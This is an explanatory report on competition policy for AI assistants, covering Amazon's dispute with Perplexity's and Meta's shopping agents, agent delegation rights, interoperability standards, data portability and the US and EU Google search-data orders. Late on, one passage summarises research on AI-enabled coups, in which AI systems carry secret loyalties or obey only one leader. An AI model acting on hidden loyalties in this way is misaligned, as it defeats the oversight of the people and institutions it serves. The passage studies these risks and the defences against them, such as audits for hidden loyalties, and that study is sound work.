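WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to agents. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the facts presented so far. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, or what would happen if Perplexity turned out to have more control over the Assistant. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

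Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case then returned to the district court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. That accusation could matter a great deal, because the panel's reasoning depends on what those servers do. If Amazon can show that they control more than the panel understood, it could try the hacking claim again. Perplexity had won the argument over a temporary ban,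 but the case was still undecided when Amazon filed the new complaint.

### Why the same ruling may not help Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the day before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Muse's users now see a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the terms they agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

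In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit's ruling concerns agents on a shopper's own machine. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). When Muse opens an Amazon page, the request presumably comes from Meta's computer, so Amazon has a stronger argument that Meta, rather than the user, is accessing its site. Meta can reply that the user gave the instruction and owns the account.

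This distinction is odd from the user's point of view, since she gives both agents the same request and gets the same coffee filters. But a cloud agent can keep working while her laptop is closed, and many people will want to use one that way. If courts adopt the distinction, developers will have a legal reason to run agents on users' devices, where operating system makers have more control over those agents.

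Meta wants Muse to shop on Amazon without Amazon's approval, while it fights a European order to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp.

### What the services stand to lose

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue. Like the Chinese delivery apps, it would lose some of that income if agents did the shopping and nobody saw the paid placements.

Amazon also has an experimental agent of its own, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Some small retailers complained in January 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. This makes it harder to separate Amazon's argument that agents should respect a shop's decision from its interest in having people shop through Amazon.

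The concern about fraud is more general. A shop may notice a stolen account because the thief types differently or signs in from an unfamiliar computer, but an agent hides these signs by making all its users look alike. Agents also add to a shop's server costs. An agent that checks 200 products before buying one makes the shop send 20 times as many pages as a customer who looks at ten.

Free-riding could also discourage investment. Suppose a shop spends €2 million a year on testing coffee machines and publishing the results. If agents read the reviews and then buy from a cheaper shop that tests nothing, the first shop may stop testing. A shop can limit how many pages an agent opens or require it to identify itself, which deals with much of the load and some of the fraud. These measures don't replace the lost advertising income or sales. A shop that wants to recover those has to charge agents,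 raise its prices or keep agents out.

### A right to send an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a limited right for users to authorise an agent to do what they may do themselves in their own accounts. The agent couldn't do anything the user couldn't do, and the user could withdraw its authority at any time. The right wouldn't cover general data collection or getting around security checks, and it wouldn't require a shop to build a special connection.

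Zhang and Xu compare three rules by their effect on investment. Suppose a developer has to spend €10 million to make an agent work reliably with one shop, and the agent then creates €15 million of value. If the shop controls access, it can wait until the developer has spent the money and then demand half of the €15 million. The developer would get back only €7.5 million, so it never builds the agent, a problem economists call hold-up.

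If users have an unconditional right to send agents to services, the developer builds the agent. But suppose the agent also causes €4 million of fraud and other harm to people who don't use it, which the developer could prevent by spending €1 million on security. The developer doesn't spend the money because it doesn't bear the harm.

Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certified delegation, in which a shop must accept agents that meet set standards of security and accountability but may refuse all others. In this example, the total gain is:

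| Who controls access | What happens | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The developer doesn't build the agent | €0 |
| The user | The developer builds it without enough security | €1 million |
| The user, if the agent has a certificate | The developer builds it and pays for security | €4 million |

This ranking can change. If the harm were €6 million instead of €4 million, the unconditional right would be worse than letting the shop refuse. Certification could also be too expensive for all but large developers, and whoever issues the certificates would gain the kind of influence Google has under the Android order. Zhang and Xu's own simulations use assumed numbers to illustrate the theory and don't estimate what would happen at Amazon.

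Pattison and colleagues reach a similar position by starting from the user's rights. They argue that an agent needs no rights of its own because it only exercises rights the user already has. They conclude that a platform should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means available. They also want agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose how they treat agents.

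An agent's duty to identify itself and a service's duty to admit it have to be imposed together. If Perplexity had to identify the Assistant but Amazon could still refuse it, Amazon could block it within minutes. If agents had a right of access but didn't have to identify themselves, a shop couldn't tell an agent working for a customer from one working for a thief.

Proposals to let users delegate control of their accounts are older than today's AI agents. The ACCESS Act, which US senators introduced in 2019, would have let users of the largest communications platforms appoint an outside company to manage their accounts and settings. That company would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, and would have owed duties to the user. A House committee approved a 2021 version that concentrated on data portability and interoperability,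 but it never became law. The Senate version was aimed at services such as Facebook, so it probably wouldn't have opened Amazon's shop to users' agents.

Without such a law, antitrust gives agents little help against a shop that blocks them. Under *Trinko*, even an American monopolist can refuse most dealings with rivals. In Europe, the *Android Auto* ruling applies to platforms that a dominant company developed for others to use. Amazon developed its marketplace for outside sellers, but an authority would have to explain why the marketplace is also a platform for outside shopping agents.

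A right to delegate would probably help small developers most, because they have very little to offer Amazon in return for access, while Meta and OpenAI can offer money or customers. But the right could also strengthen the leading assistants, since they would no longer have to bargain with the shops they send customers to. Marro and Torr acknowledge that people could become locked into particular agent systems instead of platforms.

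### Who writes the standards?

A common standard saves work when services are willing to admit agents. Without one, connecting five assistants to 1,000 shops would require developers to build 5,000 separate connections. With one, they would build a single interface for each shop and each assistant, or 1,005 in total.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives assistants a standard way to use a service's tools. A shop publishes a list of functions, such as "search products" and "place order", with a description of each and the information it needs. The assistant reads the list, chooses a function and sends the request in a set format. Agent2Agent is for shops that have their own agent. The shop's agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and the user's agent gives it a task and receives progress reports. Neither agent has access to the other's internal workings. Other standards cover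 buying and paying.

| Standard | What it standardises | Origin and governance |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | How an assistant finds and uses outside tools and data | Anthropic, 2024; a Linux Foundation fund since December 2025 |
| Agent2Agent | How agents find one another and pass on tasks | Google, April 2025; the Linux Foundation since June 2025 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | How an assistant sends a shop an order and payment details | OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, which were its maintainers at launch in September 2025 |
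| Agent Payments Protocol | How an agent proves that its user approved a payment | Google, with payment companies, September 2025 |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | How assistants and shops handle a purchase from search to after-sales service | Google, with Shopify and large retailers, January 2026 |

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit organisation that hosts software that competing companies develop together. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation fund that holds MCP, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it. Anthropic can therefore no longer withdraw the standard or charge for it. But the fund's board mainly handles money and membership, and the engineers who maintain MCP still decide what goes into it. The companies that can pay the most engineers to work on a standard usually have the most influence over it.

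A leading company can also shape a standard from outside by adding features that work only in its own product. OpenAI built the apps inside ChatGPT on MCP but added its own way of displaying buttons and pictures. The extension became shared after OpenAI and Anthropic worked with other developers on a common version. In the 1990s, by contrast, Microsoft gave developers tools for the programming language Java that produced programs which ran properly only on Windows. In 2001, the appeals court held that Microsoft could lawfully make an incompatible version of Java but could not deceive developers about the incompatibility. Antitrust law therefore gives only limited protection against a company that openly fragments a standard.

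Protocols for commerce are already more fragmented than protocols for tools, because OpenAI and Google back different ones. A shop that wants customers from both ChatGPT and Gemini may have to support both. Large retailers can manage that easily, and an agent can write some of the connecting code, as Marro and Torr expect. But if shops need OpenAI's approval to appear in ChatGPT, OpenAI can still exclude one that follows the protocol perfectly.

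The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that companies develop agentic-commerce standards through transparent, open and collaborative processes, so that no dominant company, or group that includes one, gains excessive influence. It wants the standards to be fully interoperable and as open as security allows, with open-source software where possible. The concern about groups is relevant to foundations whose main supporters are the leading AI developers. Newcomers may have to follow standards they did not help write.

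The recommendation isn't binding, and the authority prefers to try non-binding measures before new rules. Even if every company followed it, Amazon could adopt an open standard and still refuse Muse, just as Tencent can keep agents that use China's national standard out of WeChat.

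## Do data portability and data sharing loosen the leaders' hold?

A new assistant that works on every phone and shopping site still starts without the years of conversations that ChatGPT has stored. Competition policy offers two remedies. Data portability lets a user move her own data to another service. Data sharing requires a leading company to give rivals data about many users, including those who never switch.

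Data portability is useful for transferring what an assistant has learned about one person, such as her dislike of shared rides, while data sharing is better for what a developer has learned from all its users, such as which taxi firm's form has two boxes for the pickup time. One user's chats would hardly help a new assistant with that form. Its developer could learn a lot from millions of people's histories, but it would first have to attract them as users.

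### The right to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another. The company must supply the data free, normally within a month, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. If technically feasible, the person can have the company send the data directly to the other company. The right covers data that a company processes automatically under a contract or with the person's consent.

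EU privacy regulators interpret data a user has "provided" to include what a company observes, such as a list of clicks, but not what it infers. A ChatGPT user can therefore demand a copy of her message complaining about missing the 7:40 train. She has a weaker claim to a note in which ChatGPT concluded that she is usually late. A separate right lets her see that note, but not necessarily in a form that another assistant can use.

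Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring a gatekeeper to give users, and any company they authorise, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. Continuous access matters to someone who uses two assistants, because a copy made in June won't include the job she started in July. But this duty applies only to designated services, and by July 2026 the Commission hadn't designated any AI service. For now, it mainly helps a user who wants to give a rival assistant her data from Google Search or YouTube.

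### What moves between assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users download their chats. Anthropic also supplies a prompt that asks another assistant to write out everything it remembers about a user. The user pastes the prompt into her old assistant and copies the answer into Claude. In March 2026 Google added a similar tool to Gemini, and also let users upload an archive of chats from another assistant.

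| What the user has built up | Getting it out | Using it in the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | A downloadable file | Gemini can import an archive; other assistants can at least read parts of it as a document |
| Memories | A list to copy, or a summary the old assistant writes | Claude and Gemini have import tools, but the new model may interpret or drop some entries |
| Preferences, such as "answer briefly" | Copy and paste | Usually works, though another model may follow the same words differently |
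| Connected accounts, such as email and calendar | Not transferable | The user must connect and approve each one again |

There is a good security reason for the last row. When someone connects her calendar to ChatGPT, the calendar company gives OpenAI a digital key that works only for OpenAI. A key that any other company could use would be dangerous to put in a download.

Developers gain customers from good import tools and lose them through good export tools, so import tools will probably improve faster. Copying memories through a prompt also depends on the old assistant listing them in full. A developer could train its assistant to write a vague summary instead, and few users would notice what was missing.

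### When is switching worth the trouble?

A user gains by switching if

V > (1 − p)M + h

where V is how much more the rival assistant is worth to her, M is the value of her stored history, p is the share of that value that transfers usefully, and h is the hassle of moving. The table shows how much better the rival must be over the next year.

| Value of history (M) | Share that transfers (p) | Hassle (h) | Rival must be better by more than |
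|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | 0% | €5 | €65 |
| €60 | 50% | €5 | €35 |
| €60 | 90% | €5 | €11 |
| €60 | 90% | €40 | €46 |
| €5 | 0% | €5 | €10 |
| €5 | 90% | €5 | €5.50 |

A user is better off with a half-complete export that takes a few minutes to sort out than with a nearly complete one that takes an afternoon. Portability also does little for someone who has just started using an assistant, because she has little to lose by switching.

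Suppose the value users place on the rival is spread evenly, from €50 less than their current assistant to €50 more. Nobody switches at a threshold of €65, 15% switch at €35, and 39% switch at €11. If a user values the two assistants equally at first, the threshold is also how much worse the current one can become before that user leaves.

Agents increase both M and h. If reconnecting an account is €2 worth of trouble, reconnecting ten adds €20 to the threshold, and a memory file cannot reduce that amount.

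A regulator could measure p by giving an assistant the same 100 requests three times, first with a user's full history, then with no history, and then with a history that had been exported and reimported. If the assistant handled 90, 70 and 84 of them well, the full history would have added 20 successes and the transferred history 14, so the transfer would have preserved 70% of the benefit. Using the same assistant each time would keep differences between models from affecting the result.

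### How portability can help the incumbent

Wing Man Wynne Lam and Xingyi Liu argue in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* (2020) that portability can make it harder for rivals to enter a market. In their model, people give the incumbent more data because they know they can take it with them later. The incumbent uses the extra data to offer services that a rival can't reproduce from the exported file.

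The switching rule shows when this might happen. Suppose a cautious user tells her assistant little, so her history is worth only €20 to her. None of it transfers, and she values avoiding the hassle of moving at €5. A rival must be worth €25 more to her before she switches. A new portability right then reassures her, and she lets the assistant read her email and remember everything. Her history is now worth €100, but only half of that value transfers, so a rival must be worth €55 more.

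If half of a history's value transfers, portability backfires once users build up more than twice as much history as they would without it. If 90% transfers, they would have to build up more than ten times as much. A portability right that only partly works is therefore the riskiest for competition, and that may well be the kind users of assistants get, since chats transfer more easily than the conclusions drawn from them. The user in the example still gains a more useful assistant.

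### Phone numbers and bank accounts

From November 2003, American mobile operators had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a rival. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found that average prices then fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest ones. Prices fell most for heavy users, who probably had the most to lose by changing their number.

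But portability doesn't necessarily help small companies. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) argued that mobile number portability could favour large operators that offered cheap calls within their own network, and found evidence of this in Hong Kong. Once people could switch freely, more of them moved to the network their friends used. Leading assistants could benefit in the same way if they have better deals with shops.

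A phone number is also much easier to move than an AI agent's memory. It's a single item that works equally well on every network, so p is 100%.

Banking is a closer comparison. In 2017 the UK's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies through a common connection, which opened in January 2018. By mid-2025 more than 15 million people and businesses were using it, mostly to add budgeting apps, lenders and payment services while keeping their old bank.

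A system like Britain's open banking might help people use several assistants at once more than it helps them switch. A French legal AI assistant could read the relevant part of a user's ChatGPT history while she kept using ChatGPT. But British banks had to use a common format and pay for an organisation that made the system work, and assistant developers have no comparable obligation.

### *United States v. Google*

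Data portability lets users take their own data to a rival, but the developer they leave keeps what it has learned from everyone else. American and European authorities have each ordered Google to share some of what it has learned from people's web searches, on different legal grounds.

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads shown with results. He also found that Google had charged more for those ads than competition would have allowed, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*.

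Google paid phone makers, mobile operators and browser developers billions of dollars to make it the exclusive default. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia's remedies decision of 2 September 2025, states that half of all American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020. The contracts also kept rivals from collecting data. Google trains one of its ranking systems on 13 months of searches and clicks, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

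Generative AI barely featured in the trial over Google's liability, but the first witness at the remedies hearing presented it as a threat to Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Google argued that the remedies shouldn't extend to AI companies, because chatbots weren't part of the markets it had monopolised. Mehta disagreed because chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, and Google could repeat with Gemini what it had done with search if the remedies excluded AI companies. OpenAI had asked Google for search results to support ChatGPT's answers, and Google had declined.

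Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default positions or show choice screens. Besides banning exclusive contracts, including those for Gemini, he ordered Google to share some of its data:

| Data | Does Google have to share it? | Mehta's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of its index of web pages | Once | Rivals can use a single copy to start building their own |
| Searches, results and clicks | At least twice, up to a limit | Google got its scale partly through the illegal contracts |
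| Searches and clicks used to train RankEmbed, a newer ranking model | At least twice, up to a limit | They improved Google's results, especially for rare searches |
| Its database of facts about people, places and things | No | It doesn't come mainly from users' searches |
| Advertising data | No | Too little evidence that sharing would increase competition |
| User data for training Gemini models | No | No proof that Google's search data made its AI answers better |

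Rivals pay Google's "marginal cost" for the data, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case*. They don't get the ranking models. They may also buy Google's live search results, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. The judgment lasts six years.

A rival has to meet security standards and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or with companies in those markets. Mehta added "or with" so that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. A further *Memorandum Opinion* from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), dated 5 December, limits eligible AI products to those for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function. That includes general-purpose assistants but probably excludes an agent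 that only books taxis. Companies must also show each year that they still qualify, because a business could otherwise take the data and drop its plans to compete.

The American order depends on Google having broken the law. Courts may take away the benefits of illegal conduct, and Google got some of its data that way. A court couldn't make OpenAI share its users' chats on this basis unless OpenAI had broken the law to get them.

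### The appeal

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the order to share data and search results. It argued that even if it won, it could never recover trade secrets it had already handed over, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Google accepted other restrictions in the meantime, including a one-year limit on contracts for preinstalling its apps.

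Judge Mehta refused Google's request for a stay in the search monopoly case on 7 May because the data sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Nobody yet had a concrete idea of the harm the sharing might cause. Google may ask again.

The government has appealed too, asking the higher court in July to overturn Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers argued in October that without a ban on these payments, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google mainly argues that it won customers by competing on the merits, which antitrust law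 never forbids (brief quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court overturns the finding that Google broke the law, the data sharing ends too.

### Europe's search-data decision

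Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so the European Commission didn't need to prove a violation. But according to the Commission, Google's first offer excluded AI chatbots and removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches. Hardly any company took it up. On 16 July 2026, the same day as its Android order, the Commission adopted a decision specifying what Google must provide, starting in January 2027.

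Google must supply the searches people type, the results they see, where those results rank, what people click on, and each search's language and device type. Recipients get new data for up to five years, but each search's data arrives at least seven days after the search. They can use it to understand searches, rank pages and decide which pages to index. A developer may use it to improve how an assistant looks things up on the web, but not to train a general-purpose AI model.

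A chatbot must offer web search and have had at least 50,000 monthly users of that service in the EU over the past year. Its developer must also either have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. ChatGPT has had web search since October 2024, so it should meet the two-year condition. Anthropic is more than two years old but added web search to Claude only in 2025, so on a literal reading it would have to wait until 2027. The rule would also delay a French start-up that is more than two years old and has just added search.

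The price covers Google's extra costs of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Google can sometimes charge an additional margin to very large search engines, which might include ChatGPT, but never to small or medium-sized companies.

Even so, the formula may burden small recipients because all recipients split the shared running costs equally. If those costs are €5 million a year and five companies take the data, each pays €1 million. That is 1 cent per user for a company with 100 million users and €20 per user for one with 50,000. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, Bing and DuckDuckGo are expected to benefit before European search engines such as Ecosia and Qwant, because they already have the systems to use the data.

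### How private is the shared data?

Before sharing the data, Google must take out names, account details and exact times, and separate each person's searches from one another. It must then remove unusually long searches and those containing rare terms, such as a street address or password. Finally, it must make locations less precise and remove further searches until each user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, that group will have at least 29,000 people.

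Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records and may not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check recipients before they receive the data, within six months of when they start using it, and every year after that.

Google says it will have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The word "history" is misleading, because recipients won't see one person's searches together. Keeping them separate prevents the best-known kind of anonymization failure, such as AOL's in 2006. AOL published some 20 million searches under numbers instead of names, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia by reading all the searches under one number.

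But a single search can also reveal someone's identity. Mehta gave the example of a person in a small town who looks up a rare disease. Privacy experts for both sides in the American case agreed that the raw data would expose people, but that Google could share some data safely after altering it.

Google also objects in its appeal that users don't know about the sharing and haven't consented to it, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The EU relies on anonymisation instead of consent, so the strength of this objection depends on the evidence that anonymisation fails. Google's argument about irreversible harm is better, because nobody can take back leaked data. If ten recipients each have an independent 1% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is almost 10%.

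Stronger anonymisation also makes the data less useful, especially because rival search engines mostly fall behind on rare searches. Suppose a rival already has 20 of Google's 100 different searches, and a filter removes 70 of the other 80. The rival receives 30 searches, but only 10 are new to it. Google therefore has a commercial reason to filter heavily, as well as a real privacy reason.

Its concerns justify testing the data thoroughly before release, but not withholding all of it. The Commission could pay outside researchers for each person they identify in a sample, and publish how many distinct searches remain after filtering. It already plans to review the rules every two years and can change them sooner if new tests show a problem.

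### Would search data help an assistant?

When someone asks ChatGPT which trains are running during a strike, it can query a search engine, read the pages that come back and base its answer on them. Developers call this grounding. Shared data on which results people click could help OpenAI learn which pages they find useful, so ChatGPT would be less likely to rely on an outdated timetable.

The benefit of sharing data is probably modest. Judge Mehta found no proof that Google's huge advantage in search data made its AI answers better than its competitors'. Google considered training its base Gemini models on searches and clicks but decided the benefits didn't justify it. Allcott and colleagues expected Bing to gain almost no market share from access to Google's data.

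RankEmbed, the newer ranking model, produces better results than earlier models with a hundredth of their training data. This suggests that good engineering can make up for a lack of data, and that a small company could do a lot with limited data.

An assistant without its own search engine would probably benefit more from live results, which the American order offers and the European one doesn't, because week-old data wouldn't include this morning's train cancellations. Google gives Gemini access to parts of its search features that outside customers don't get, so even a company that pays Google for search results may start at a disadvantage.

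Search data is even less useful for carrying out tasks. It can show which firm people looking for a taxi in Lyon tend to click on, and whether they quickly return to Google. It doesn't show how to complete the firm's booking form or whether the taxi arrived.

The orders may also strengthen OpenAI, the market leader in assistants. They were meant to weaken Google's hold on search, but OpenAI can receive the same data as a small search engine and has far more money to spend on using it.

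### What sharing agent data would require

To share what agents learn, a developer would have to record the task, the website, each step the agent took, any corrections the user made, and the outcome. Companies would need a common format, or a rival couldn't tell whether "failed" meant the payment didn't go through or the user changed her mind.

Records of agents' tasks would be much harder to anonymise than searches. A taxi booking includes a home address, a phone number and a time when the house may be empty. The EU protects people's searches by separating them, but a booking record is useful because its steps stay together. If records of a task could also be shared only when at least 1,000 users had done it, they would leave out the small taxi firms whose websites give new agents the most trouble.

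Developers could instead share what went wrong without sharing anyone's booking. For example, they might warn newcomers that the taxi firm's form has a second pickup-time box. But criminals could learn from these reports which websites confuse agents, so developers might have to tell a website's owner about a security flaw before telling anyone else.

The leader would also have to share data often, because websites change. A regulator would need to set a price that covered the cost of finding and fixing failures as well as sending the data. If rivals got every fix immediately and almost for free, the leader would have less reason to look for problems. Prüfer and Schottmüller expect the opposite, because a leader without a data advantage must keep improving. A delay of a few weeks would leave the leader some reward for finding a fix first.

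Neither existing order provides a legal basis for making agent developers share data. The Digital Markets Act requires data sharing only from search engines, and no court has found that an agent developer built up its data illegally. EU legislators could extend the requirement to large assistants. A simpler first step might be to ask taxi firms and shops to publish how their booking forms work, which would give every agent the same information without disclosing anyone's records.

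## What control would remain if these remedies worked?

If every remedy discussed so far worked, a user could wake any assistant by voice, have it order from any shop, and move her history to a rival in a minute. But the assistants she could choose from might still run on the same few models in the same few companies' data centres. She also wouldn't be able to see why her assistant picked one taxi firm over another.

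### Many assistants, few suppliers

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A market of 20 assistants, each with 5% of users, scores 500, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If the 20 assistants rent their models from three developers with equal shares, the model market scores 3,333. Each developer can then raise costs for about a third of the assistant market, even though users see 20 brands.

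*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several competing models may also depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (Von Thun and Hanley, 2024) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two thirds of cloud computing. It also cites estimates that Nvidia designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, roughly 80 to 95% of the most advanced chips.

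Even the most popular assistant can depend on a supplier. In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had used an exclusive cloud deal to restrict OpenAI's computing power (Scarcella, 2025, *AI users sue Microsoft in antitrust class action over OpenAI deal*). Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT's price per token reached 100 to 200 times that of competitors. The comparison comes from a price war in February 2025, when some competitors were charging very little.

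In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. The Autorité de la concurrence welcomed this and asked the Commission to consider also designating the marketplaces where cloud companies rent out models, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The Autorité wants those marketplaces to give all developers access and fair visibility. Such a rule could stop Amazon from hiding a rival's model, but it wouldn't create another frontier developer or chip manufacturer.

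### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer's best model may not be available to buy. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for months. Most people also couldn't use Google's Gemini 4 Carbon while it led a ranking.

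Developers have good reasons to delay releasing a model, such as safety testing or a shortage of computing power, but they can use it in their own research while they wait. Suppose an unreleased model makes its developer's 1,000 researchers 60% more productive, while the best model on sale makes a rival's 1,000 researchers 20% more productive. The developer gets the work of 1,600 people and the rival gets the work of 1,200. The gap widens if the developer's extra work produces an even better internal model.

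Competition law barely applies to this advantage, because an unreleased model has no market share and no customers to overcharge. To force its sale, an authority would probably have to show that the model was an essential facility.

Exclusive access could also have political consequences. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from the fact that anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove that obstacle:

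- A leader could replace those people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- A developer's staff could build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies later use.
- A small group could have sole access to models that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Competition helps most against the risk that one group alone has access to the most capable models, because a group is less likely to be far ahead if several developers have similar models. But each additional developer is another group that could misuse its models, and rivals can't respond to capabilities they don't know about. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend measures that antitrust doesn't provide, including audits for hidden loyalties, disclosure of what internal models can do, and rules against helping with a coup. They are forecasting what could happen once AI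 systems can replace many soldiers and officials, and nobody has yet staged a coup this way.

### Where two assistants look when people shop

A developer can influence purchases without having the best model. The Autorité de la concurrence tested which websites ChatGPT and Gemini use when people ask for shopping advice. It automatically generated 350 questions, with 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 on hotels, and staff checked them. Each question on electronics or appliances had a follow-up asking for offers with prices from French retailers, which added 200 questions.

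Between 20 and 30 May 2026 the authority put all 550 questions to both assistants through their APIs, with web search switched on, and recorded which sites they consulted. The table lists some of the leading sites and the number of questions for which each assistant consulted them. A dash means the site wasn't among that assistant's ten most consulted.

| Site | ChatGPT, first questions (350) | ChatGPT, follow-ups (200) | Gemini, first questions (350) | Gemini, follow-ups (200) |
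|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a discussion site | 306 | 171 | – | – |
| Wikipedia | 112 | 53 | – | – |
| YouTube | 30 | – | 68 | – |
| Idealo, a price-comparison site | – | 32 | 41 | 174 |
| Cdiscount, a retailer | – | – | 66 | 125 |
| Fnac, a retailer | – | 53 | – | 99 |
| Darty, a retailer | – | 68 | – | 84 |

ChatGPT almost always ran four web searches per question. Gemini averaged 2.8 for first questions and more than six for follow-ups. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which helps explain why it used more English-language sites.

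Users can't learn much about this from the sources an assistant cites. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 306 of the first questions but cited it for only two. The Reddit pages may not have affected the answers, but someone who checked only the citations would hardly know that ChatGPT had consulted them. Gemini's API didn't return citations that the authority could compare.

Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more than twice as often as ChatGPT did. Google may be favouring its own service, or its search engine may rank video reviews highly. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It recorded sources and didn't assess whether the recommended products were good value. The authority also says the results aren't statistically significant and the assistants may behave differently in their apps. Future agents may choose products directly from shops' catalogues without searching the web.

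A regulator could test for steering by asking an assistant the same question many times while changing one fact, such as whether a shop pays the developer a commission, but it would need the developer's help. The authority has published its code and data, so other researchers can at least repeat the simpler test.

Competition may discourage steering that users can see, such as labelled advertisements, but users can't react to commissions they don't know about. According to PPC Land, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026, and Anthropic promised the next month to keep Claude free of them. Users who dislike advertisements can therefore switch to Claude. Perplexity dropped its own advertising tests because it feared losing users' trust.

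### Why merger review missed the AI partnerships

Merger review lets an authority block a company from buying a rival before the purchase harms competition. But large technology companies have mostly invested in AI developers without buying them. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and von Thun and Hanley counted $6 billion that Google and Amazon had put into Anthropic by 2024.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it gives one company a new level of control over another. The law firm Macfarlanes lists three levels: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and legal control. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA decided that Microsoft hadn't moved from material influence, which it had held since 2019, to control in practice, so there was no merger to review. According to Verdict's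 *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA reached this decision 15 months after first asking for comments and said it did not mean the partnership raised "no competition concerns".

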